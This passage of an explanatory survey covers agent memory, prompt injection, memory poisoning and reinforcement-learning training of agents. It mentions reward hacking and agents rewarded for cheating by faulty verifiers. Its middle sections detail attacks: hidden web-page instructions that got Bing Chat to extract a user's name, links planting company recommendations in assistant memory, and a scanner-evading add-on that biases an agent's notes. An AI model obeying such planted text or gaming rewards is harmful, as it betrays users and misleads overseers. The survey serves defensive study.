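Anyone can read, correct or delete entries in such files, which is much harder with a model's weights. But loading a file only adds text to the prompt. Anthropic warns that Claude treats these notes as context, not as enforced rules, and tells developers who need to block an action to use a separate program that runs before the tool call. The files also create new risks, because a hostile entry can affect every later session and personal details can change how an agent treats the user.

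### Why early agents went in circles

AutoGPT, a popular program from 2023, ran GPT-4 with tools in a loop. It split a user's broad goal into smaller ones and worked through them in the style of ReAct. Wang and colleagues built a version of it for Minecraft. This version needed an average of 92 rounds of prompting to make its first wooden tool, while Voyager needed six. In the new world, it failed all 12 runs. AutoGPT was not designed for Minecraft, so these results may understate what it could do elsewhere.

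Agents of this period often repeated themselves. Without a plan, a character in *Generative Agents* would eat lunch at noon, at 12:30 and again at one. In Shinn and colleagues' household games, ReAct often acted as if it were holding an object that it had never picked up, then continued for many steps without finding the mistake. Such loops occur because an agent chooses its next action based on the text in its context window. If an action fails and the only response is "Nothing happens", that text hardly changes, so the agent is likely to choose the same action again. In a long task, the record of earlier attempts may also no longer be in the window.

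These agents lacked more than memory. When Wang and colleagues gave AutoGPT Voyager's library of programs, it succeeded in four of the 12 runs in the new world, while Voyager succeeded in 11 without the library. GPT-4 divided the tasks into steps for both agents, so Voyager most likely did better because it checked whether each step had worked. The Rust experiment also suggests that checking matters, since lessons made the results worse when the model had no tests.

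In some tasks, the model also couldn't work out what to do differently. ReAct had done worse than human experts in the simulated store WebShop. Shinn and colleagues added written lessons and tried 100 shopping requests there, but stopped after four rounds because the agent wasn't improving and its lessons were unhelpful. Fixing this required training the model to choose better actions rather than storing more text.

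Agents have since overtaken people on some tests of this kind, including the computer tasks of OSWorld-Verified. Using memory to guide later actions has been harder. *MemoryArena* (2026) links tasks across several sessions, so an agent must use in one session what it learned in another. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), models with nearly perfect scores on LoCoMo scored between 40% and 60% on MemoryArena. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) tests whether memory helps an agent learn from as many as 500 earlier web tasks. The records of those tasks can total up to 115 million tokens, far more than any current context window holds.

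## Attacks through what agents read and remember (2023–2026)

The traveller's request, the results of tool calls and the notes in memory files all reach the model as text in one context window. Most software can keep commands and data apart. A database can receive a command and a customer's name through separate channels, so it never runs the name as a command. A language model receives both through the same channel. The harness labels each piece of text with its origin, but the model has only learned to follow those labels, and sometimes it fails to. If a hotel review contains an order to forward the guest's booking confirmation to a stranger, the agent may carry it out. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them.

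Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker could carry out prompt injection remotely, whereas early research had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They hid instructions in a web page and opened it in Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing Chat, an assistant based on GPT-4, could read the page. The hidden text told the assistant to get the user's real name without raising suspicion, but did not specify how. In one session the user asked about the weather. Bing Chat answered, asked about the user's plans and work, and learned that the user was a journalist. Once it had a name, it pressed the user to open a link that would have passed the name to the attacker.

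Bing Chat normally ended a conversation when a user typed a known prompt for breaking its rules, but it obeyed such prompts when they came from a web page. Greshake and colleagues wanted to show what was possible and did not measure how often their attacks worked. One attack, on the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, was much less effective when the planted text was part of a larger program.

### How the harm grows with access

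The damage depends on what else the agent can do. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) examines web browsers with a built-in agent. An attacker who can only inject text can add false information to the chat history. If the agent can also send data out, the attacker can steal the chat history. If it can also fetch private data, such as the user's email, the attacker can steal that too.

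The flight agent has all three abilities: it reads pages written by strangers, has the traveller's passport number and fills in web forms. Each service the user connects through the Model Context Protocol may add private data, untrusted text or another way to send data out. An injection can also spread from one assistant to another. Greshake and colleagues built a mock email assistant that read a hostile message, looked up the user's contacts and forwarded the message to them, so their assistants could read it too.

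### How often attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. It covered 41 scenarios for agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In one scenario, the user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and a fake marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. A user who reads only the final reply would not notice such an attack.

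The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models from the 2025 generation and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%). The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly safer, if at all.

Participants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. That seems right as far as the attackers' knowledge goes, but the rates also average over skilled and unskilled participants, and a real attacker may need only one success. If each try had an independent 0.5% chance of success, at least one of 200 tries would succeed 63% of the time.

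Repeated attacks on an agent are not independent in practice. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4.6. A single attack on an agent using a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th try. If every try had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight would have been enough to reach 79%. Some targets must have been compromised within a few tries, while others resisted many more.

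Later models did better. The figures for OpenAI's models come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and those for Claude Opus 5 from The Decoder.

| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 tries | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 tries | 78.6% (57.1% with extra safeguards) |
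| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated attacks | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks | 0.21% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test, 15 tries | 2.0% |

Only results from the same test are comparable. On the test by Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, the rate had been 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.6% for Mythos 5, which had the best result up to then when Anthropic introduced it.

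### An attack that waits in memory

In a session without memory, an injection stops working when the session ends. Greshake and colleagues gave their mock assistant a simple store for notes, and planted text led it to save part of the attack there. After a reset the assistant behaved normally. Then the user asked it to read its notes on the last conversation, and the attack took hold again. (It made the assistant talk like a pirate.)

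This was an early case of memory poisoning, in which someone plants false or hostile entries in an agent's persistent memory to affect later tasks. By 2026 harnesses loaded the notes automatically, without users having to ask. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) splits such an attack into three steps: the agent must save the false memory, the memory must reappear in a later session, and the agent must act on it. The attacker controls only a document that the user opens once, and never sees the memory or the later session.

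They made 700 pairs of false memories and documents, including news articles, legal filings and code, and added a reusable attack text to each document. Some of the memories were about tastes and beliefs, such as a preference for one brand of drink, and others were about actions, such as where to upload the user's files. The table shows the results for memories about actions with two of the six models. Each row assumes that the steps before it succeeded.

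| Step | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent saves the false memory | 91.5% | 6.5% |
| It comes back in a related task | 96% | 94% |
| The agent acts on it in a related task | 79% | 60% |
| It comes back in an unrelated task | 13% | 14% |
| The agent acts on it in an unrelated task | 13% | 6% |

Claude's protection came almost entirely from not saving false memories in the first place. Once a false memory was stored, Claude acted on it in most related tasks. Claude was also much less careful about tastes and beliefs, saving 64.2% of the false memories about them. The harness also made a difference, as GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories in setups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's.

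Over all three steps, attacks on actions succeeded in 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated ones. The low rate on unrelated tasks is a weak protection, since an attacker can choose a subject that comes up often. Some products also skip the second step. Pulipaka and colleagues describe ChatGPT as placing every stored memory in the context window. They repeated 25 of their successful attacks by hand on the live ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 worked on each.

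Businesses were already trying to plant recommendations in the memory of real users' assistants. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, written for this purpose. The links were often behind a button offering to summarise a page with AI. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a request to summarise the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were legitimate businesses in fields such as finance, health and law, and one sold security products. Microsoft did not measure how many of the attempts changed a later recommendation. In several cases, behaviour that people had reported earlier no longer occurred.

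### Biased notes from ordinary comments

All these attacks contain an instruction to remember something, which a filter can look for. *MEMORY Wins All*, a paper by Seo, Choi and colleagues for a 2027 conference, describes an attack that leaves this instruction out of the content the agent reads. It targets an OpenClaw agent that summarises social media for its user every day and keeps notes. The attacker posts comments that state an opinion in ordinary language, for example that one car brand is better than another. The attacker also publishes an add-on for summarising social media, which the user must install for the attack to work. The add-on recognises the attacker's comments by a hidden statistical pattern in their wording and has the agent save them as observations about what people are discussing. The add-on itself contains no opinions, and it passed all eight security scanners that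 the researchers tried and the checks of OpenClaw's official add-on store.

The researchers wrote 7,000 comments about brands, celebrity rumours, politics and public figures, and tested seven models on a private copy of a social network. They asked each agent for recommendations and opinions. For the six smaller models, 97.9% of answers on average matched the planted opinion, compared with 17.9% when the agent's memory was empty. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 91.0% and 41.8%.

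A planted opinion in memory affected GPT-5.5 less when it summarised emails than when it drafted them. When the opinion was favourable, the summaries leaned that way in 33.3% of cases about celebrities and 50% about politics. When the user had expressed no view, at least 93.3% of the drafts leaned toward the planted opinion. When the user had explicitly taken the opposite side, GPT-5.5 still weakened the user's position in 86.7% to 100% of drafts, depending on the subject. It did so more often than the smaller GPT-5.4 mini on brands and public figures.

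The attack depends mostly on the add-on. When Seo and colleagues removed both the selection of marked comments and the special format of the notes, only 3% to 22% of answers from DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched the planted opinion, compared with 6.5% to 45% when the memory was empty. The planted comments alone thus had little or no effect, since ordinary ones outnumbered them. A model's existing knowledge also offers some protection. Records supporting well-known conspiracy theories about historical events swayed 28% of answers, but 63% when made-up names replaced the famous ones.

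Seo and colleagues also tested an agent without planted comments. It summarised 120 real Reddit discussions, saved the summaries and answered a question about each topic. The share of answers leaning in one chosen direction rose from 45% with no memory to 55% with a summary of all comments, and to 73.3% when the agent had kept only the comments on that side. With a sample of 120, the ten-point rise is weak evidence. The larger rise suggests that what an agent keeps can bias it even if every comment is genuine. Agents can also go wrong through their own accumulated experience, without an attacker.

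### Private data in memory, and what deletion removes

Memory gives an attacker more to steal. OpenClaw's file about the user is in the context window even when the agent reads a hostile page, and Mem0 extracts facts that an attacker would otherwise have to search months of conversation to find. Su and colleagues list the theft of memory (exfiltration) among the risks of agents that keep information between tasks. An attacker may also plant a false memory to steal data later. The one about file uploads in *Hidden in Memory* would turn an ordinary export into a leak weeks after the user had closed the document that planted it.

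Most assistants let users view and delete stored entries, and Microsoft advises users to remove any they don't recognise. Deleting an entry keeps it out of later prompts, but it doesn't bring back data the agent has already sent, and copies may remain elsewhere, such as in MemGPT's message database or OpenClaw's daily notes. In *Generative Agents*, a general conclusion drawn from a false entry would remain after that entry was deleted, but it is stored with references to the entries that support it, so software could find and remove the conclusion too. Seo and colleagues call for agents to record where their memories come from.

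Clearing an assistant's memory also does not change a model's weights, so if a company has trained a model on a conversation, the model may still retain parts of it.

### What the defences achieve and what they cost

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to resist injections from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that had learned through self-play, in which models compete with each other. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra. Astra appears to have lost little usefulness, since OpenAI says it is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests. But those tests measure reluctance in general, and a model that has learned to ignore instructions in documents could still fail a user who wants it to follow some, such as the steps in a colleague's email.

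Filters check text before the model acts on it. In the experiments of Seo and colleagues, a filter based on a language model flagged all 7,000 comments that carried an explicit order to update memory, but only 0.1% of the comments that expressed the same opinions without an order. A second filter, which checked notes as the agent saved them, caught 82.1% of the planted notes overall and 63.0% of those on politics, its worst topic. It also wrongly flagged 5.6% of neutral comments. The error rate in real use is probably higher, because this filter looks for one-sided opinions, and many of the preferences that users want an agent to remember are one-sided.

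A simpler option is to tell the model in its standing instructions not to save memories from outside documents. A plain version of this rule hardly helped GPT-5.5, which still saved 94.6% of false memories about tastes and beliefs. An automatically optimised version cut this to 1.2%. When Pulipaka and colleagues let the attacker adapt to the new rule, the rate rose from 1.2% to 15.2% for GPT-5.5 and from 6.2% to 64.6% for Kimi K2.6. The models still saved memories when users directly asked them to, so the rule did little harm to normal use.

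Other defences assume that the model will sometimes obey the attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, Gray Swan and several universities, argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security rules in the software around it. One way is to separate trusted plans from untrusted data. Before reading any web page, the flight agent could fix a plan to search for flights, compare fares and book one with the saved card. Text on an airline's site could then affect which fare it picks but could not add a step that emails the passport number to someone. This makes the agent less flexible, and many tasks require it to change its plan after reading something. If the agent reads on the airline's page that the flight has moved to another airport, its fixed plan has no step for finding a new transfer.

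Limiting permissions means removing one of the abilities that Trail of Bits describes. An agent that reads untrusted pages but has no access to private data has little to leak. An agent with private data and no way to send anything out can't leak it, but it also can't do tasks such as booking a flight. Developers can instead let the agent send messages and make payments but require the user's approval for each one, which makes the agent less autonomous.

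Neither method would stop every attack described here. Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions that fit the agent's task, such as marking an email as read, which an email assistant must be allowed to do. An agent can also make a biased recommendation without breaking any permission.

### Whether training can solve the problem

The case for training models to resist prompt injection is that attack success rates have fallen quickly. Anthropic reported that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and The Decoder reported that the model may have solved injection for browser agents. OpenAI's tests show a similar fall. Training also has an advantage over permission rules, because a well-trained model can recognise that a stranger's email should not determine what counts as urgent, even when the rules allow the action.

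OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* supports making models more robust but says this is not enough on its own. Dziemian and colleagues point out that attackers who adapt have broken defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%.

The results are consistent with both views. Zero successes in 129 random trials would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%, at 95% confidence, and attackers don't choose their methods at random. OpenAI's 0.21% comes from attacks by GPT-Red, which was also used in training, so an unfamiliar attacker might succeed more often. Even if the rate held, at least one of 1,000 independent attacks on an agent would succeed 88% of the time. Such a rate may be acceptable for an assistant that reads a few pages a day and asks before it pays. But the case for outside limits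 is strong for an agent that works unattended with access to a company's files, where that rate is hard to accept.

Training against injections teaches a model to ignore instructions from strangers, but the comments in *MEMORY Wins All* contain no instructions. The agent is supposed to learn from what it reads, so months later, in a different task, it would have to judge how much weight a stranger's opinion deserves.

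## Reinforcement learning trains models to act over many steps (2024–2026)

Most agents of 2023 learned to act from examples, and until 2024 developers used reinforcement learning mainly to improve single answers. The usual method was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) describe in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*. As in WebGPT, developers first trained the model to imitate good answers, then trained it against a reward model that predicted which answers people would prefer.

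People need a lot of time to judge a model's work, especially on long tasks. A person can compare two paragraphs about flights to Boston in a minute, but judging a forty-step booking means reading the whole record. For many tasks, software can check the result instead, for example by comparing a maths answer with the known one or by running a program's tests. A reward based on such a check is called a verifiable reward, and it can be computed quickly enough for a model to practise on millions of attempts.

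In 2024 OpenAI used RL to improve reasoning in its model o1. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method and models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that learned to predict text and then began RL, without a stage of imitating worked solutions in between. It earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. The content of its reasoning didn't affect the reward. DeepSeek trained it for 10,400 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million attempts. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches.

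DeepSeek avoided reward models for these tasks because, in its experience, large-scale training leads to reward hacking, where the model finds answers that score well without being better. The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, also had to handle tasks such as writing, which have no simple check. DeepSeek used reward models for those, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

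### How GRPO works

DeepSeek's training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same task:

1. The current model attempts the task $G$ times.
2. A check gives each attempt a reward, $r_1$ to $r_G$.
3. The algorithm computes each attempt's advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the group.
4. Training adjusts the weights to make the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more probable, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less probable.
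5. Two limits keep the model from changing too fast. The algorithm gives no further credit once a probability has moved too far from its value when the model made the attempt, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting away from an earlier copy of itself.

The advantage of attempt $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

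Suppose the flight agent tries the same booking eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433$, or about +1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. If seven of the eight attempts succeed, each success gets only about +0.38 and the one failure gets about −2.65. The rarer outcome therefore has the larger effect per attempt.

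If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The same happens if all eight succeed. Training tasks therefore can't be too hard or too easy for the current model. If a model solves a task 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success only 15% of the time.

An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model, called a critic, to predict the reward from each point in an attempt. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves the memory and computing power a critic needs.

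### Learning to search

DeepSeek-R1-Zero reasoned without tools. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, to use a search engine while it reasons. When the model writes a query between two special markers, the software pauses it, finds three passages in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and adds them to the context window. The model then continues reasoning, and either searches again or answers. It receives a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise, with no separate reward for searching or for writing good queries.

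When a model uses a tool, the rollout contains text that the model didn't write. If training treated all the text alike, it would also make the Wikipedia passages in successful rollouts more probable, so the model would partly learn to write encyclopedia articles rather than to find and use them. Jin and colleagues therefore used loss masking, which leaves the retrieved text out of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The model still reads the passages, but only the tokens it wrote affect the update.

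The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on seven sets of questions, all with versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Answering directly, without search | 18.1 |
| Prompting the model to search repeatedly as it reasons | 23.9 |
| RL without search | 27.6 |
| Fetching passages once before the model answers | 30.4 |
| Search-R1 without loss masking | 34.3 |
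| Search-R1 | 43.1 |

Before training, the model did worse when prompted to search repeatedly than when given passages once. Search-R1's gain therefore came from learning to use the search engine as well as from having access to it. The training questions came from two of the seven sets, but accuracy also improved on the other five. The model also searched more often as training went on, although only the final answer earned a reward. A smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, gained less. Its best version reached 32.5%, compared with 27.0% when the model received passages once.

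These results came from PPO. With GRPO, the same 7-billion-parameter base model reached 35.0%, and a version already trained to follow instructions reached 39.6%. GRPO learned faster, but its reward collapsed during long training runs.

### One reward for many actions

Search-R1 needed only a few searches per question, but the flight agent might take forty actions and then receive a single reward of 0 or 1. Working out which actions deserve credit is called the credit assignment problem, and GRPO's solution is crude. As Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models*, it gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If the agent wastes three steps and still books the right flight, training makes those three steps more likely too.

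This can still work, because useful actions occur more often in successful rollouts. Suppose half of the flight agent's rollouts check the bag fee before paying, and 60% of these succeed, compared with 20% of the rest. In a very large group, 40% of all rollouts succeed, so each success gets an advantage of +1.22 and each failure −0.82. Rollouts that check the fee have an average advantage of +0.41, compared with −0.41 for the others. If an unnecessary search is equally common in successes and failures, the rollouts that include it have an average advantage of zero. In a group of eight, however, chance can easily hide such a difference, so the agent needs many rollouts to learn which of its forty actions matter.

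More detailed feedback can reduce that number. Zhang and colleagues' general description of agent training includes rewards for progress at individual steps. A critic, as in PPO, can estimate whether the situation improved after each action. *ToolVerse* (2026) adapts GRPO to compute advantages that account for separate turns. But a critic is another model to train, and an agent can learn to collect rewards for intermediate steps without finishing the task.

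Long rollouts are also slow. In *Li²SAO* (2026), a coding agent may take up to 300 turns and an hour on one attempt, and training uses 64 graphics processors (GPUs). In one coding-agent experiment in *PEARL* (2026), producing rollouts took 81.8% of the total time, even though it had four times as many GPUs as the weight updates. If all rollouts have to finish before the next update, much of the hardware sits idle until the slowest one is done.

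Many developers therefore use asynchronous training, in which the model continues to produce rollouts while its weights change. *MOLT* (2026) reports that this made training 2.40 times faster. The drawback is that some rollouts come from older versions of the model. The software for *Li²SAO* can load new weights between two actions of the same rollout, so an agent may start a task with one version and finish it with another.

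### Where agents practise in 2026

An agent also needs somewhere to make mistakes safely. Developers can't let it buy thousands of real plane tickets, so they build environments, which are programs that imitate the tools and track what has changed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes OpenEnv, a shared standard for such programs. The `reset` command starts a new attempt, and `step` performs an action and returns the result, a reward and a signal that shows whether the attempt is over. For the flight agent, `reset` could restore a mock airline database, and the final check could look for exactly one booking on the right date, with a bag, for under 400 dollars.

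The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) gives a picture of how a recent model trains in such environments. Keye-VL-2.0, a model for images and text from the Chinese company Kwai, practised three kinds of work:

- In coding tasks, it solved programming problems with automatic tests and repaired existing software. For the repairs it worked in an isolated container, where it read logs, edited files, ran tests and submitted its changes.
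- In tool tasks, it used simulated APIs from more than 150 domains. The reward depended on whether it changed the simulated data correctly, recovered from tool errors and followed instructions that the user gave over several turns. The developers randomised the names of tools and their parameters, so that it had to read the descriptions and couldn't rely on memory.
- In search tasks, it searched one or more times before answering. The reward depended mainly on the final answer, with some smaller checks on the intermediate results when these were available.

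Writing each environment by hand is slow. A language model can simulate the tools instead, but *ToolVerse* warns that it may invent results or lose track of earlier changes. For example, the model may forget that a seat has been sold and reward the flight agent for selling it again. *ToolVerse* therefore turns existing descriptions of tools into working programs that use the Model Context Protocol. It maps which tools need the output of others, then uses this map to generate long tasks. For example, a booking tool needs a flight number from a search tool, so a task can require the agent to use both in that order.

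In RL training, the checks on an agent's work matter as much as its tools. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which describes a series of models trained heavily with RL, states that agents need meaningful tasks paired with reliable verifiers. A faulty verifier can reward an agent for cheating. The MiMo developers released environments, training software and a small model for other researchers to train. They also trained models in several harnesses, which should make the models less dependent on any one harness's tools and formats.

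### What base models can already do

In April 2025 researchers at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University questioned whether RL with verifiable rewards teaches models anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL using pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If RL creates new ability, the trained model should solve problems that the original (base) model can't solve in any number of attempts. If RL only makes the model more reliable, the base model should catch up as $k$ grows.

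The trained models were better on a single try, but with more tries the base models caught up and then moved ahead. This happened in mathematics, programming and problems with images, and with several families of models. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version when each had 128 tries. The base models could solve almost all the problems that the trained models solved.

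A simplified example shows how RL can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@128. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test on any one attempt. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@128 is 99.9%. After RL, it has a 50% chance on four-fifths of the problems and never solves the rest, so its pass@1 is 40% and its pass@128 is 80%.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the base models' correct answers were lucky guesses, since a wrong argument can end in the right number. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in one benchmark. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is even less likely in programming, where the answer has to pass every test. Unlike reinforcement learning, training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions raised its pass@k at every $k$,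 so pass@k can detect new ability.

Even if RL only improves reliability, it can greatly increase autonomy. In one of Yue and colleagues' experiments, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. If a task consisted of four such problems, the chance of solving all of them on the first try would rise from 0.5% to 3.3%. The trained model is therefore the better choice for the traveller's booking, though a programmer who can test hundreds of attempts might still solve more problems with the base model.

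### Problems with the measurements

The gains on a single try may also be smaller than they seem. In September 2025, Tu, Wu and colleagues reported in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that some studies gave the trained model more attempts than the base model, or used different prompts and settings. When Tu and colleagues retested published models under the same conditions, Open-RS3-1.5B fell from a reported 46.7% to 30.9% on the 2024 AIME, and STILL-3-1.5B from 39.3% to 31.5%. Other models scored slightly higher than reported. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, and chance and settings alone can move a score by three to five points.

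Some models had probably also seen the test problems in training. When Tu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 80% of each problem in MATH-500, an older test, it gave the right answer 58% of the time, but it never did so on the newer 2025 AIME. Memorised answers can make gains from RL look like better reasoning, but they can also make a base model look more capable over many attempts. Yue and colleagues mostly used Qwen models, although they found the same pattern with a Llama model, for which memorisation seems less likely.

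A trained model can also score higher by answering questions it would previously have left unanswered. On one set of factual questions, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered and DeepSeek-R1 only 81. R1 was more accurate on the questions both models attempted, at 34.6% compared with 27.5%, and its stated confidence was closer to its real accuracy. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters left 2,492 questions unanswered before reasoning training with RL and 63 afterward, while its accuracy on the questions it attempted both times stayed at about 17%. Training a model to imitate a reasoning model's answers had almost the same effect, so RL isn't the only cause.

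For an agent that works alone, this can outweigh a gain in accuracy. If the flight agent can't find the bag fee, it should stop and ask, but a score that counts only correct bookings doesn't reward it for asking. An agent that guesses needs more supervision, even if it's right more often. Tu and colleagues therefore want researchers to report unanswered questions and confidence alongside accuracy.

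### Longer training and tools

Yue and colleagues tested models that answered without using tools, and suggested that longer training or interaction over many turns might produce new abilities. Later researchers tried both. Liu and colleagues' *ProRL* (2025) trained a model for much longer and periodically reset the copy of the model that limits how far training can change it. According to Tu and colleagues' summary, the trained model found solutions that sampling the base model didn't produce, with the largest gains where the base model had been weakest. When Tu and colleagues retested the trained model, some scores rose and others fell, one by 8.7 points. These tests measured average accuracy on single tries, so they don't settle whether the model gained new abilities.

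Ordinary training still gives results like those of Yue and colleagues. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that the base model solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 tries, while the trained model solved 19. The team cancelled a planned longer run because of this. A difference of one problem means little, but the trained model solved none of the ten problems the base model had failed. The team hadn't tried ProRL's method, so this result doesn't contradict ProRL's.

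The case that RL gives models new abilities is stronger when they use tools. An agent that looks up a film's director and then the director's nationality can't write the second query until it has seen the first result, however often it tries. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 questions of this kind, with up to five rounds of searching and 64 tries per question. The base model solved 77. RL on 200 training questions raised this to 81, while training the base model to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 questions lowered it to 73.

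The comparison with the base model is weak evidence. The RL agent solved five questions that the base model didn't and missed one that it did, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. Failing all 64 tries also doesn't prove that a question is beyond the base model, since a model that solves a question 1% of the time will fail all 64 more often than not. The advantage over imitation is harder to attribute to luck, since RL solved nine questions that imitation didn't and missed only one that it did. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL mostly shifts probability towards strategies the base model already uses. On a single try, the trained agent was slightly worse, at 33.5% compared with 36.3%, so even if it gained new ability, it would be less useful to someone who lets it work unattended.

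Other experiments with tools found improvements at both small and large numbers of attempts. In *KARL* (2026), which trains an agent to search for information, the trained agent's best score in two attempts exceeded the base model's best in sixteen. Sixteen may be too few to show that training added a new ability, since Yue and colleagues' base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with the trained ones. But a single attempt by the KARL agent was as good as the base model's best of eight, which is valuable for autonomy whether or not the ability is new.

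*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested more training methods and models. Agents trained with GRPO, PPO or a third algorithm that assigns credit in more detail stayed ahead of their base models as the number of tries grew. This held in a grid game, multi-turn programming and a test of command-line work. Together with *KARL*, this makes it likely that Yue and colleagues' result doesn't apply to all agents that use tools.

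Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that RL can help create abilities when combined with search, interaction or new information that lets the model reach solutions it otherwise couldn't. The paper holds that reward alone only makes some of the model's existing behaviour more likely. On this view, Search-R1's improvement comes from the model, search engine and reward together.

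### How often a model has to succeed to learn

A model can only learn from successes that occur in training, so the line between new and existing ability may depend on how much it practises. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, tested this in a text game. A key opens a locked chest 80% of the time. Occasionally the lock has changed, and only a hammer works. One failure with the key is probably bad luck, but several suggest that the lock has changed. If locks change with probability $\nu$, the probability that this one has changed after $k$ failures is

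$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1 - \nu)\,0.2^k}$$

When 5% of locks change, the probability that a lock has changed is 21% after the key fails once and 57% after it fails twice, so the best strategy is to try the key twice and then switch to the hammer. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games they had generated, so they knew exactly how often players switched in each model's training data.

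Before RL, the models copied the uncertainty in those games and chose the hammer 56% of the time after two failures. RL raised this to 77% and lowered the share that switched too early, after one failure, from 22% to 10%. This made the models more reliable and better at deciding when to give up on a method that usually works.

The result was different when the models had rarely seen the switch. When it appeared in at most one in 232 decisions after two failures, none of 90 training runs learned it. RL even made switching rarer, because the key still worked most of the time and kept earning rewards. But when the researchers gave the one-in-232 models four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch, which showed that the earlier runs had failed because they were too short.

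The researchers could predict which runs would succeed by counting groups of attempts in which at least one used the hammer and won. A run had a 50% chance of learning the strategy if about 35 such groups were expected over the run, a 10% chance with 10, and a 90% chance with 80. Once a run succeeded, the model usually applied the new strategy to all nine obstacles in the test. In one case, the model never tried the alternative tool on a particular obstacle during RL, but its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points.

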